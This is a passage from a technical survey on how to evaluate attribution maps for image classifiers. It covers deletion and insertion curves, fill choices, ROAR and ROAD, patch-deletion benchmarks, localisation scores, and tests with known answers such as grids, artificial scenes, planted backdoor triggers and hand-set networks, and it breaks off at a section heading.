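*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes the basic procedure, pixel-flipping. The tester ranks the pixels by their scores in the map, replaces the highest-ranked ones, records the network's output, and continues down the ranking. Petsiuk and colleagues popularised a pair of such curves in their paper on RISE. The deletion curve starts from the complete photograph and removes the highest-ranked pixels first. The insertion curve starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. Let $x_{-q}$ be the photograph with the top fraction $q$ of its pixels replaced, and $x_{+q}$ the blank image with the top fraction $q$ restored. The area under each curve is then

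$$\mathrm{Del}=\int_0^1 p_c(x_{-q})\,dq,\qquad \mathrm{Ins}=\int_0^1 p_c(x_{+q})\,dq$$

A faithful map should have a small deletion area, because the probability drops sharply early on, and a large insertion area, because a few pixels are enough to restore it. Testers usually approximate the areas by changing 5 or 10 per cent of the image at a time.

Removal can also start with the least relevant pixels (LeRF, least relevant first) instead of the most relevant (MoRF, most relevant first). The probability should then stay high for as long as possible. With the same fill, LeRF removal produces the same images as insertion, in reverse order, because deleting the bottom 80 per cent of the ranking leaves the same picture as restoring the top 20 per cent. MoRF removal mainly tests whether the network needs the top pixels, and LeRF removal whether those pixels are enough. In *Navigating Disagreement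 Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) study two simpler measures based on the same contrast. One is how far the score falls when the marked part is removed, and the other is how far it falls when only the marked part is kept. They prove that the two measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders, and argue that a tester has to justify the choice of measure by the purpose of the explanation.

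A single area also does not show the shape of the curve. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) compares a new kind of mask with occlusion maps. The new masks had the better area on both tests, but occlusion did better on both for the first 20 per cent of pixels, and again on insertion once about 60 per cent had been restored. Someone interested only in the brightest spots of a map might reasonably prefer occlusion. The area can also fail to reflect how much of the image a map marks. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) gives an example in which two masks for the same digit both had a deletion area of 0.118 and had insertion areas of 0.981 and 0.986, although one marked far more of the picture than the network needed.

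Developers of new methods still rely on these scores. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) uses deletion and insertion to measure faithfulness, and also reports localisation scores. *Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) searches for an ordering of image regions, judging candidate sets partly by the network's confidence, and reports average improvements of 36.3 per cent in insertion and 39.6 per cent in deletion. This search optimises something close to what the test measures. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimises the insertion curve directly. It points out that a high area under the curve shows only that the restored pixels are enough to produce the output along one particular sequence of images, and that the score does not constrain the computation inside the network.

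### How the fill can change the winner

Suppose a tester cuts the goldfinch photograph into four equal patches, which show the bird's body, its head, the meadow and the thistle. Map A ranks them in that order, and map B ranks them in reverse. The table gives invented probabilities for "goldfinch" as the tester removes the patches in the order each map ranks them, most relevant first.

| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
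|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey fill, map A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Grey fill, map B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Blur, map A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| Blur, map B | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.44 |

Each area adds up four strips of width one quarter. For map A under grey fill it is

$$\tfrac14\left(\tfrac{0.90}{2}+0.40+0.30+0.20+\tfrac{0.10}{2}\right)=0.35$$

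The map with the smaller area is better, so grey fill favours map A and blur favours map B. The network could well behave like this. A blurred body is still yellow, so blurring it lowers the class probability less than covering it with grey. A blurred thistle might resemble some other flower and raise the probability of another class, which a plain grey square would not do. Changing the order of removal does not resolve the disagreement. Because B is the reverse of A, the LeRF curve of each map is the MoRF curve of the other, and each fill still favours the same map.

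Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tried several fills on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. Their "black" and "white" fills used values outside the range of any test scan, and a third fill used the darkest value in each scan. They also tried attention masking, which needs no fill because it excludes a patch from the transformer's attention calculation. The table shows deletion areas for a random order and for the two best methods, Grad-CAM and a version of attention rollout that uses class-score gradients.

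| Removal | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| Darkest value in scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

Which of the two methods scores higher depends on how parts of the image are removed, as Poolpol and colleagues emphasise, but the gaps between them are well within the confidence intervals. The comparison with random order is more informative. The best map beat a random order by only 0.009 under black fill, but by 0.176 under attention masking. A tester using only black fill might have concluded that none of the maps was worth much. Attention masking works only on transformers, and the network still receives an unfamiliar input unless its training included incomplete images.

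A comparison can also be unfair if only one of the methods uses the class score. In the same experiment, Grad-CAM used it and attention rollout did not. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its deletion area under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than the 0.413 for attention rollout. Part of Grad-CAM's advantage had therefore come from using the score of the class being explained.

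The fill does not always matter this much. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested ten methods on four architectures and three datasets with black fill, and report that the trends stayed the same with blur, random noise and other fills. They object to the standard test for a different reason, which is that it measures the evidence for "husky", while a user may want to know why the label was "husky" and not "shih-tzu". They therefore also track the gap between the two classes' probabilities as they remove the marked regions.

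### Unfamiliar images and telling holes

As with occlusion maps, the score may fall partly because the damage makes the photograph unlike the training images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7 to 0.5 per cent. But new networks trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.5 per cent, so most of the information needed for the label had survived the damage and the original network could not use it.

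Hooker and colleagues showed how this misleads a tester with a small artificial example. They generated data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and ranked the 12 useless features first, which is the worst possible explanation. The accuracy of a linear classifier dropped quickly as these features were removed without retraining, so the ranking looked good. When the classifier was retrained, its accuracy did not change until all 12 useless features, 75 per cent of the total, had been removed. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) likewise concludes from experiments with random removal that both the lost information and the unfamiliar look of the images cause the fall seen in pixel-flipping.

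The hole itself can also carry information. If a map marks the goldfinch accurately, removing the marked pixels leaves a hole shaped like a bird. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that has to say whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map removes the object, and the position of the hole then gives the answer away. With $C$ for the class, $M$ for the mask of removed pixels, $x'$ for the damaged image and $I$ for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, they write

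$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate a network trained on the damaged images can be. The tester wants only the first term on the right, which is the information in the remaining pixels. The second term is the information in the hole's shape. The third term would cancel the second if the hole were hard to see in the damaged image, but a fixed fill colour makes the hole obvious, so the third term is close to zero.

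Rong and colleagues then measured the leak on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten categories. They trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone. With masks from a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, its accuracy was almost 80 per cent, compared with about 85 per cent for a network given the full pictures.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' procedure, ROAR (remove and retrain), deals with the unfamiliar images by training new networks on similar ones. The tester computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of pixels with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the damaged training images, and measures its accuracy on the damaged test images. Lower accuracy indicates a better map. Testing 18 variants of attribution methods on ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food-101 (dishes) required 540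 modified datasets, with five ResNet-50 networks trained on each.

Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did worse than a random choice of pixels, on all three datasets and at every level of removal. They did no better than an edge detector either. SmoothGrad also fell short of random. Two relatives of SmoothGrad did far better than everything else. If $g_{ij}$ is the attribution of pixel $i$ in the $j$-th noisy copy of the image, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad compute

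$$a_i^{\mathrm{SQ}}=\frac1n\sum_j g_{ij}^2,\qquad a_i^{\mathrm{Var}}=\frac1n\sum_j g_{ij}^2-\Big(\frac1n\sum_j g_{ij}\Big)^2$$

The two are almost the same when the average of $g_{ij}$ is close to zero. Squaring without averaging made the basic methods only slightly better than random.

The result was alarming for users of gradient maps, but ROAR evaluates a new network, which may have learned to use pixels that the original one ignored. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) had already warned that the positions of missing pixels can give the retrained network extra cues. This could help explain how a map can do worse than random, since randomly chosen pixels don't trace an outline. Hooker and colleagues themselves note that images contain redundant information, so accuracy may hold up until every part of the bird that is sufficient to identify it has been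 removed. They therefore tested several levels of removal. They also tried keeping the top pixels and removing the rest, but this showed little difference between the methods.

The computation required has limited what later studies could check. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) tested eight methods at five levels of removal, with three runs of each. This required 120 trainings, so it used CIFAR-10 because ImageNet would have taken too long. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) used CIFAR-10 for the same reason. When pixels were removed according to Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation, it found no drop in accuracy until 70 per cent of them were gone. Results on such small images are weak evidence of how the methods would rank on full-size photographs.

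### A fill that is harder to spot

ROAD (remove and debias), the alternative of Rong and colleagues, hides the hole so that neither its shape nor its strangeness affects the network as much. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j}=\tfrac16\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours})+\tfrac1{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

When a missing pixel's neighbours are also missing, their equations depend on each other, so a computer solves them together. Adding a little random noise then prevents a network from recognising the fill by its smoothness. A small network trained to find the replaced pixels did so almost perfectly when the fill was a fixed colour, and much less well with this fill.

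The fill also made retraining largely unnecessary. One CIFAR-10 test removed the 10 per cent of pixels that smoothed Integrated Gradients ranked highest. When a fixed colour replaced them, accuracy was 44 per cent for the original network and 75 per cent for a retrained one. With the new fill, the figures were 68 and 70 per cent. The rankings of eight attribution methods with and without retraining had a rank correlation of 0.84 for MoRF and 0.94 for LeRF, up from 0.15 and 0.09. ROAD therefore skips retraining, and took 33 seconds to evaluate one method, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR.

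Rong and colleagues presented agreement between the two removal orders as the other main advantage of the new fill. The table shows the rank correlation between the MoRF and LeRF rankings of the eight methods, including results when a generative network fills the removed parts with natural-looking content.

| Dataset and procedure | Fixed colour | ROAD's fill | Generated content |
|---|---|---|---|
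| CIFAR-10, retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10, not retrained | 0.01 | 0.58 | −0.07 |
| Food-101, retrained | −0.26 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Food-101, not retrained | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.44 |

On Food-101, where the pictures were larger and a ResNet-50 replaced the ResNet-18, ROAD's fill improved agreement only when the networks were retrained, from −0.26 to 0.26. Without retraining, which is how ROAD works, agreement fell from 0.32 to −0.03. Rong and colleagues point out that the methods' curves were very close together, so small differences could reorder them. They also argue that perfect agreement may not be desirable, because a method may be good at finding irrelevant pixels and poor at finding relevant ones. Still, a tester with full-size photographs cannot count on the consistency that ROAD showed on CIFAR-10. The eight methods were all versions of Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation,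 so the table does not cover methods such as Grad-CAM or RISE. Natural-looking fills are not a safe alternative, because the generative network sometimes added new features, such as markings on a dog.

### Why blurred maps score better

In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, revised for a 2026 workshop, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) dispute both ROAR and ROAD. They began with two control explanations that ignore the network. One removes pixels at random across the image, and the other removes a single random rectangle of the same total area. On CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, a ResNet-50 retrained with half of each image removed was 71 per cent accurate when the missing pixels were scattered and 28 per cent accurate when they formed a rectangle. The network can infer scattered pixels from their neighbours, but not a whole missing part such as the bird's head. By ROAR's standard the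 rectangle is a much better explanation, though neither control contains any information about the network.

Blurring a map makes its marked areas more like solid blocks. Song and colleagues blurred maps from several methods and two controls, using CIFAR-10, CUB-200 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Blurring improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. Many differences were small, and squared Grad-CAM maps, which are already coarse, gave inconclusive results. Among unblurred maps, a straight-line fit on a measure of blurriness accounted for 82 to 95 per cent of the variation in ROAR accuracy. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* had earlier reported that smoothing one method's maps raised their ROAR result to the level of Grad-CAM's.

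Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network. If $Z$ stands for the network and the explanation method, $A$ for the map and $\tilde A$ for the blurred map, information theory guarantees that

$$I(Z;\tilde A\mid X)\le I(Z;A\mid X)$$

Song and colleagues also construct a case where processing the map destroys all such information but improves the ROAR score. An image has two random pixels, and its label is the value of the first. The original map ranks the first or the second pixel on top, depending on $Z$, while the processed map always ranks the first on top. The processed map contains no information about $Z$, but it scores better because removing its top pixel always removes the information that determines the label.

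This proves that a map can score better without being more informative. Blurring may still improve some maps, because averaging neighbouring scores can bring out a signal that noise had hidden. The result casts doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed more widely scattered pixels. That difference in shape may explain part of the two methods' lead. Song and colleagues recommend reporting a map's blurriness alongside its ROAR or ROAD score.

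### Deleting one patch at a time

A tester can avoid the leak by fine-tuning the network (training it a little further) on images with parts removed at random, independently of any map. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) do this in *F-Fidelity*, and also add random masking to the removal step so that the test images resemble the training ones. They checked the procedure on attribution methods they had deliberately degraded by known amounts, and it recovered the correct ranking better than earlier measures did.

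Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, matched the two kinds of images exactly. They divide every ImageNet picture into 16 square patches and fine-tune the network with one randomly chosen patch missing from half of the training images. In the test, they delete each patch in turn and measure the drop $d_m$ in the class score before the softmax. They then add up the map's scores within each patch to get $a_m$, and compare the two orderings by rank correlation:

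$$\mathrm{score}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho\big((a_1,\dots,a_{16}),\,(d_1,\dots,d_{16})\big)_n$$

This is the in-domain single-deletion score, averaged over $N$ test images. A score of 1 means that the map ranks all 16 patches correctly in every image. Because the missing patches in training are random, the network cannot infer the class from their positions, and the same fine-tuned network can be used to test every attribution method. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 took about seven hours. It raised accuracy from 76.1 to 76.9 per cent on intact images, and from 42 to 54 per cent on images missing the patch whose removal did the most damage.

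Hesse and colleagues compared 23 attribution methods, counting variants and two networks built to be explainable. The table gives some of the results on ResNet-50, alongside results from two tests that don't use fine-tuning. One of these tests also deletes single patches, and the other removes more and more of the image in steps. Higher is better in every column, but only the order within a column is meaningful.

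| Method | In-domain single deletion | Single deletion, no fine-tuning | Stepwise deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, noise baseline | 0.255 | 0.261 | 0.198 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.236 | 0.342 | 0.537 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.196 | 0.208 | 0.162 |
| RISE | 0.131 | 0.192 | 0.480 |
| Plain gradient | 0.127 | 0.183 | 0.196 |
| Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.075 | 0.168 | 0.395 |
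| Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad | 0.049 | 0.090 | 0.224 |

Integrated Gradients with a baseline of random pixel values did best among the methods for ordinary networks, but its correlation was still weak, at 0.255. SmoothGrad-Squared, which did very well in ROAR, came near the bottom. Fine-tuning changed which method ranked first but kept most of the order the same, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between the two single-deletion tests.

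The ranking was also stable when the details of the test changed. Replacing the standard fill with random noise gave a rank correlation of 0.99, and blur gave 0.96. Using four patches instead of 16 gave 0.93, and using 64 gave 0.90, although most methods scored between 0 and 0.06 with 64 patches. The evidence that the ranking is robust to the choice of fill is much better here than for stepwise deletion, but it comes from a single network design.

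### Signs, built-in explanations and network design

Attributions can be negative. If a blurred shape in the meadow looks like a warbler, deleting it may raise the "goldfinch" score, so a good map should give it a negative value. Taking absolute values would instead place it among the most important evidence for "goldfinch". In the in-domain test, taking absolute values lowered the score of Integrated Gradients from 0.255 to 0.125 with the noise baseline, and from 0.196 to 0.111 with the zero baseline. It slightly raised the score of gradient × input, a weaker method, from 0.070 to 0.103.

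Earlier studies had found that absolute scores work better than signed ones, and Hesse and colleagues found the same in their stepwise test. They attributed the conflicting results to how much of the image is missing. Stepwise deletion usually relies on a single map, computed for the intact image, even after most of the image has been removed. When they recomputed the map after each step, three methods that keep the sign, including both versions of Integrated Gradients, performed best. The sign of a map's scores therefore seems to be informative about small changes to the image, and their size about large ones.

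The two networks built to be explainable scored higher than every method applied to an ordinary ResNet-50. B-cos ResNet-50, whose layers are designed so that its whole calculation for an image reduces to one linear formula, scored 0.314. BagNet-33 scored 0.797. It classifies small areas of the picture separately and averages the results, so deleting a patch affects only the areas that overlap it. This design nearly satisfies the test's assumption that each patch contributes independently. BagNet's accuracy after fine-tuning was 68 per cent, compared with 77 for ResNet-50 and 76 for the B-cos network.

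Deleting single patches can be misleading when a network combines evidence across the picture. If the goldfinch's cap and wing lie in different patches and either is enough for the label, deleting one changes the output little, so both are scored as unimportant. The test also cannot show whether a map marks the right pixels within a patch. Hesse and colleagues defend the simplification by arguing that every explanation has to approximate the network somehow.

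Because the score depends only on the order of the patches, they also used it to compare networks. Compared with ResNet-50, most attribution methods scored higher on VGG-16 and lower on ViT-B/16. The ranking of the methods stayed fairly stable across networks. On ViT-B/16, Integrated Gradients with the noise baseline tied for first place with a form of LRP made for transformers, and attention rollout ranked in the middle. Scores fell as ResNets grew from 18 to 152 layers, and for most methods they also fell as the layers became wider. Removing batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, raised the score of every method tested, and also removing the constant terms added in each layer raised almost all the scores further. Depth, normalisation and constant terms had the same effects in VGG networks.

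Maps computed for the class score before the softmax did better than maps for the final probability, though the test may favour them because it measures drops in that same score. Differences between architectures may also partly reflect how well each network tolerates a missing patch. With its most damaging patch missing, the fine-tuned ViT-B/16 still classified 65 per cent of pictures correctly, compared with 54 per cent for ResNet-50. If a network copes well with any missing patch, the drops may be small and similar, which makes their order hard for any map to predict. Hesse and colleagues found that the more accurate networks generally had lower scores and read this as a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but this tolerance may account for some of the pattern.

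## Testing explanations where the right answer is known

A tester can compare a map with an answer fixed in advance instead of removing pixels. The easiest answers to obtain are boxes or outlines that people have already drawn around the object in each photograph. But the network may not have used the object to classify the photograph, so other tests control what it can use. Their designers join photographs into grids, draw artificial scenes, plant a cue in the training images or set the network's weights by hand.

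### Boxes, outlines and chance levels

Let $B$ be the pixels inside the box or outline, and $M$ the highest-scoring pixels of the map, down to some cut-off. Three localisation scores are common:

$$\text{pointing game}=\frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{misses}},\qquad \text{overlap}=\frac{|M\cap B|}{|M\cup B|},\qquad \text{energy}=\frac{\sum_{i\in B}a_i}{\sum_i a_i}$$

The pointing game uses only the map's highest-scoring pixel and counts a hit for each image where that pixel lies in $B$. Overlap is the area that $M$ and $B$ share, divided by the area they cover together. The energy score is the share of the map's positive attribution that falls in $B$. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) also uses relevance rank accuracy, which takes as many top-scoring pixels as the outline contains and reports the share that lie inside it.

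All these scores should be compared with a chance level. If the box covers 60 per cent of the picture, a point chosen at random scores a hit with probability 0.60. A flat map also has an energy score of 0.60, and a map that marks the whole picture has an overlap of 0.60. Exact outlines lower the chance level. In the ImageNet pictures that Nishankar and colleagues used, the outlines filled 18 per cent of the frame on average, far less than the boxes. No method they scored against the outlines averaged more than 60 per cent of its energy inside the outlines on any network, even where its pointing-game score against the boxes was perfect.

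*AtomEx* (2026) reports both precision, the share of the marked area that falls on the target, and a figure called lift. For pictures of beagles, Grad-CAM maps had a precision of 74.7 per cent and a lift of 1.04. The published figures fit a lift equal to precision divided by 0.72, which is apparently the precision expected from marking places at random. Grad-CAM seems to have been about 4 per cent better than that. LeGrad, a method for vision transformers, had a precision of 98.3 per cent and a lift of 1.37.

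A score well above chance doesn't prove that a map is right, and a low score may mean only that the network relied on the background. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) calls the right answer for ordinary photographs ill-defined because it depends on what the network learned. In *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023) also point out that an outline gives every part of an animal equal weight, whereas a network may rely more on the face than on the tail.

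### Grids and mosaics of photographs

When four photographs of different classes, one of them a goldfinch, are arranged in a 2 × 2 grid, the evidence for "goldfinch" should lie in the goldfinch's cell. The grid pointing game measures the share of a map's positive attribution that falls there. A flat map scores $1/n^2$ on an $n\times n$ grid, or 0.25 here. Despite its name, the grid pointing game is an energy score. *DAVE* uses the same name for a test of whether the map's highest point falls in the right region, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

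The network still processes the whole grid, so one cell may affect the score for a class shown in another. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, show a grid with two breeds of dog in opposite corners, where features of one dog affect the score for the other, so a map that marks both dogs could be correct. Their DiFull setting prevents this influence by passing each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and giving it its own final layers. The score for the top-left class then has no connection to the other three photographs, so any attribution there is an error. Rao and colleagues also put the same class in the top-left and bottom-right corners, to catch methods that mark everything resembling the class whether or not the network used it.

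The evaluation used 2,000 maps per method in each setting, mainly on VGG-19 and ResNet-152. Grad-CAM did well in the ordinary grid but worse in DiFull, where it marked both copies of the repeated class. This is because Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight $\alpha_k$ for the whole picture, so a feature map that responds to butterflies adds to the score of every butterfly, including one that cannot affect the output. Integrated Gradients, gradient × input and plain gradients were nearly perfect in DiFull because the derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero. Occlusion did well for a similar reason. RISE did poorly in both settings because its random masks cover pixels from several cells at once, so irrelevant cells also receive attribution.

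In the ordinary grid, however, gradient methods spread their positive scores almost evenly over the four cells. Part of Grad-CAM's lead came from having an easier task, since it usually explains only the layers after the last convolution. When Rao and colleagues applied every method at that layer, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input localised about as well as Grad-CAM. Blurring also helped, and on VGG-19 a heavily blurred pixel-level Integrated Gradients map scored higher than Grad-CAM at the last layer. Song and colleagues' warning about blur and removal scores applies here too, but positive and negative scores did separate between the right and wrong cells, so the blur seems to have brought out a real signal. Blurring did not help gradient × input on networks with batch normalisation.

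LRP scored highest at every depth when its settings gave extra weight to positive contributions, but it localised poorly with little or no extra weight. Rao and colleagues also show that two networks that compute the same function can receive different LRP maps, and that pixels with no influence on the score can get high values. A method can therefore score highest on the grid test and still fail when the network is rewritten in certain ways that leave its function unchanged. They describe DiFull as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a good method, because a map may mark the correct photograph but the wrong part of it. All seven networks they tested were convolutional.

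Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, used mosaics in which two of the four photographs belong to the target class, so the chance level is 0.5. They also counted negative attributions, which should fall on the other two photographs. With $tp$ and $fp$ for the positive attribution on target and other photographs, and $tn$ for the size of the negative attribution on the others, two of their measures are

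$$\text{precision}=\frac{tp}{tp+fp},\qquad \text{specificity}=\frac{tn}{tn+fp}$$

Fresz and colleagues built an easy set from tabby cats and sports cars, a hard one from two similar breeds of mountain dog, and a general one of 10,000 mosaics covering all the ImageNet classes. Precision was much lower for the dogs than for the cats and cars, possibly because the same features count as evidence for both breeds if the network cannot tell them apart. Based on the general set, they recommend LRP and SHAP, a method that estimates each region's average contribution over many combinations of visible and hidden regions. Neither was impressive, as no method reached an average specificity of 0.6 on ResNet-50. Integrated Gradients was mostly close to chance. The built-in explanations of B-cos networks had high precision but a specificity near zero, because they contain hardly any negative values.

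The ranking of methods by precision was fairly consistent from image to image on ResNet-50. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random rankings, was 0.88 for the cats and cars and 0.71 for ImageNet. On VGG-11, alpha stayed below 0.6. The rankings usually differed between measures. Fresz and colleagues note that a map marking one pixel in the right photograph would get a perfect score.

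### Artificial scenes

A program that draws a scene can also output the exact position of everything in it. CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark from 2021, uses generated scenes with questions about the objects in them. It treats the outlines of the relevant objects as the right answer and scores explanations by energy score and relevance rank accuracy. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) criticise this benchmark in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* because the objects cast shadows. A network can use a shadow to recognise an object, and an explanation that correctly marks the shadow loses points.

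FunnyBirds is a set of artificial bird pictures made of separate parts. A tester can redraw the same bird without its beak or wings to measure what each part contributes, without cutting a hole in the image. According to Nishankar and colleagues, FunnyBirds covers faithfulness and localisation on both convolutional networks and standard vision transformers, while CLEVR-XAI covers only localisation on convolutional networks.

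*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* places circles, squares and triangles, either filled or empty, on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The networks classify about 99 per cent of the test images correctly, which the paper takes as evidence that they rely on the shape and not the background. The paper therefore uses the outline of the shape as the right answer. This is reasonable for separating shape from background, but it may be too strict. A corner is enough to distinguish a square from a circle, but a faithful map that marked only the corners would lose points for leaving out the rest of the square.

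### Planted triggers

A backdoor is a fault that an attacker plants in a network by adding a pattern, the trigger, to some training images and changing their labels. The trained network behaves normally on clean images but predicts the attacker's label when the trigger appears. Yang and colleagues use backdoors in their benchmark, BackX. Because they know that the trigger changes the prediction, they know that a map explaining the changed prediction should mark the trigger.

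Yang and colleagues take the image with the trigger and replace the pixels that the map scores highest with the same pixels from the clean original, rather than comparing the map with the trigger's outline. If the map has found the trigger, the network should soon return to its original prediction. Because the replacement pixels come from a real photograph of the same scene, the test avoids most of the problems with grey squares and blur. Yang and colleagues rate BackX above earlier benchmarks on their own four criteria: the test should leave the network unchanged, keep images close to the training data, supply a checkable answer and use a measure that responds when a map changes. They also found that the results depend on how a tester processes the maps afterwards and which of the network's outputs the maps explain, so a fair comparison has to keep both the same.

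A trigger is unusually simple evidence because it can determine the label by itself, whatever else is in the picture. The evidence for "goldfinch" is spread over colour, outline and perhaps background, and more than one of these may be sufficient on its own. A method that reliably finds triggers may therefore be useful for detecting backdoors but still divide credit wrongly in an ordinary photograph.

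### Networks with hand-set weights

In a 2023 study, Brandt and colleagues set the weights of a small convolutional network by hand instead of training it, which removed the remaining doubt about how it classifies images. The images contain nine positions for small patterns, and logical rules define the five classes. One class requires a certain pattern at one position, another requires the pattern at two positions, a third requires it at exactly one of two positions, and a fourth requires it to be absent from four positions. To obtain the right map, they traced each class score back through the rules to the pixels.

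They scored 14 methods on how closely their values matched the correct ones on the pixels that mattered and how much of the attribution fell on those pixels, separately for positive and negative contributions. On the combined scale, where 1 is perfect, Integrated Gradients scored 0.94, gradient × input 0.90, SmoothGrad 0.67, Guided Backpropagation 0.63, Grad-CAM 0.46 and LIME 0.41. SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation did much better on positive contributions than on negative ones, with about 0.70 of their positive attribution on the right pixels but only 0.47 and 0.44 of their negative attribution.

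The same experiment also tests deletion and insertion. The deletion areas of all 14 methods lay between 0.13 and 0.18, so they barely distinguished good maps from bad ones. Guided Backpropagation had the same deletion area as Integrated Gradients and a slightly better insertion area (0.95 against 0.92), although its map was much further from the known answer.

The highest scores should be discounted somewhat. Brandt and colleagues acknowledge that Integrated Gradients, which darkens the picture towards black, suits a network whose patterns are bright pixels on an empty background. Where a pattern counts in favour of the class, their answer key also multiplies the traced influence by the pixel's value. Gradient × input also multiplies by the pixel's value, which gives it an advantage.

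The failures are more informative. Grad-CAM marked every copy of a pattern, including those in positions the network ignores, just as it did in DiFull. No method fully explained a prediction that depended on a pattern being absent, because a ReLU that has not fired passes no gradient back and the missing pattern therefore gets no credit. *BEAM* (Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues, 2027), which appeared at a conference in August 2026, extends the approach to hand-designed vision transformers. It reports both failures again, along with the imbalance between positive and negative contributions and incorrect explanations of non-linear relationships between input and output.

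Integrated Gradients' results depended on the test. It was near chance on the mosaics, near perfect in DiFull and best on the hand-built network. DiFull tests only whether a map avoids disconnected pixels, and the hand-built network has few layers and clean inputs, so its gradients contain little noise. The mosaics use a large trained network and real photographs, which is closer to ordinary use, but their correct answers are less certain. Grad-CAM's tendency to mark every copy is better established, since it appeared with both trained and hand-set weights and follows from the formula.

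### Can a map expose a known fault?

People often use explanations to find out whether a network has learned something it should not have. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) introduced several faults and tested whether attribution maps would reveal them. For one fault, they pasted all the birds in a training set onto sky and all the dogs onto a bamboo forest. The trained network then classified 97 per cent of empty backgrounds as the matching animal, so it had clearly learned to use the background.

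Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of 15 methods with two answer keys, using SSIM, a patch-by-patch measure of similarity. One key marked the whole background and nothing else. The other weighted the background by the map that the same method gave for the background without an animal. Every method scored between 0.78 and 0.98 on the weighted key, and they conclude that the maps do identify the fault. On the plain key, most scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but VarGrad, which had the highest score on the weighted key (0.98), scored 0.075. The weighted key comes from the method under test, so it partly measures whether the method is consistent, and the evidence for VarGrad in particular is weak.

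Mislabelled training images were harder to spot. Adebayo and colleagues swapped the labels of 10 per cent of the images, then compared the map for each mislabelled image with the map for the same image from a network trained on the correct label. The SSIM between the two maps ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 across all methods, so a viewer would have seen little difference.

In the same study, 54 people played the part of quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend the network for sale. The table gives the median ratings.

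| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants rejected the network with wrong labels mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong, not because of the maps. For the network that relied on the background, most said the map did not highlight what they had expected, but some recommended the network anyway. Most people can recognise a beagle without help, so the participants had little need for the maps. Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether people would rely on predictions as much in an unfamiliar field.

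### When the viewer does not know the cue

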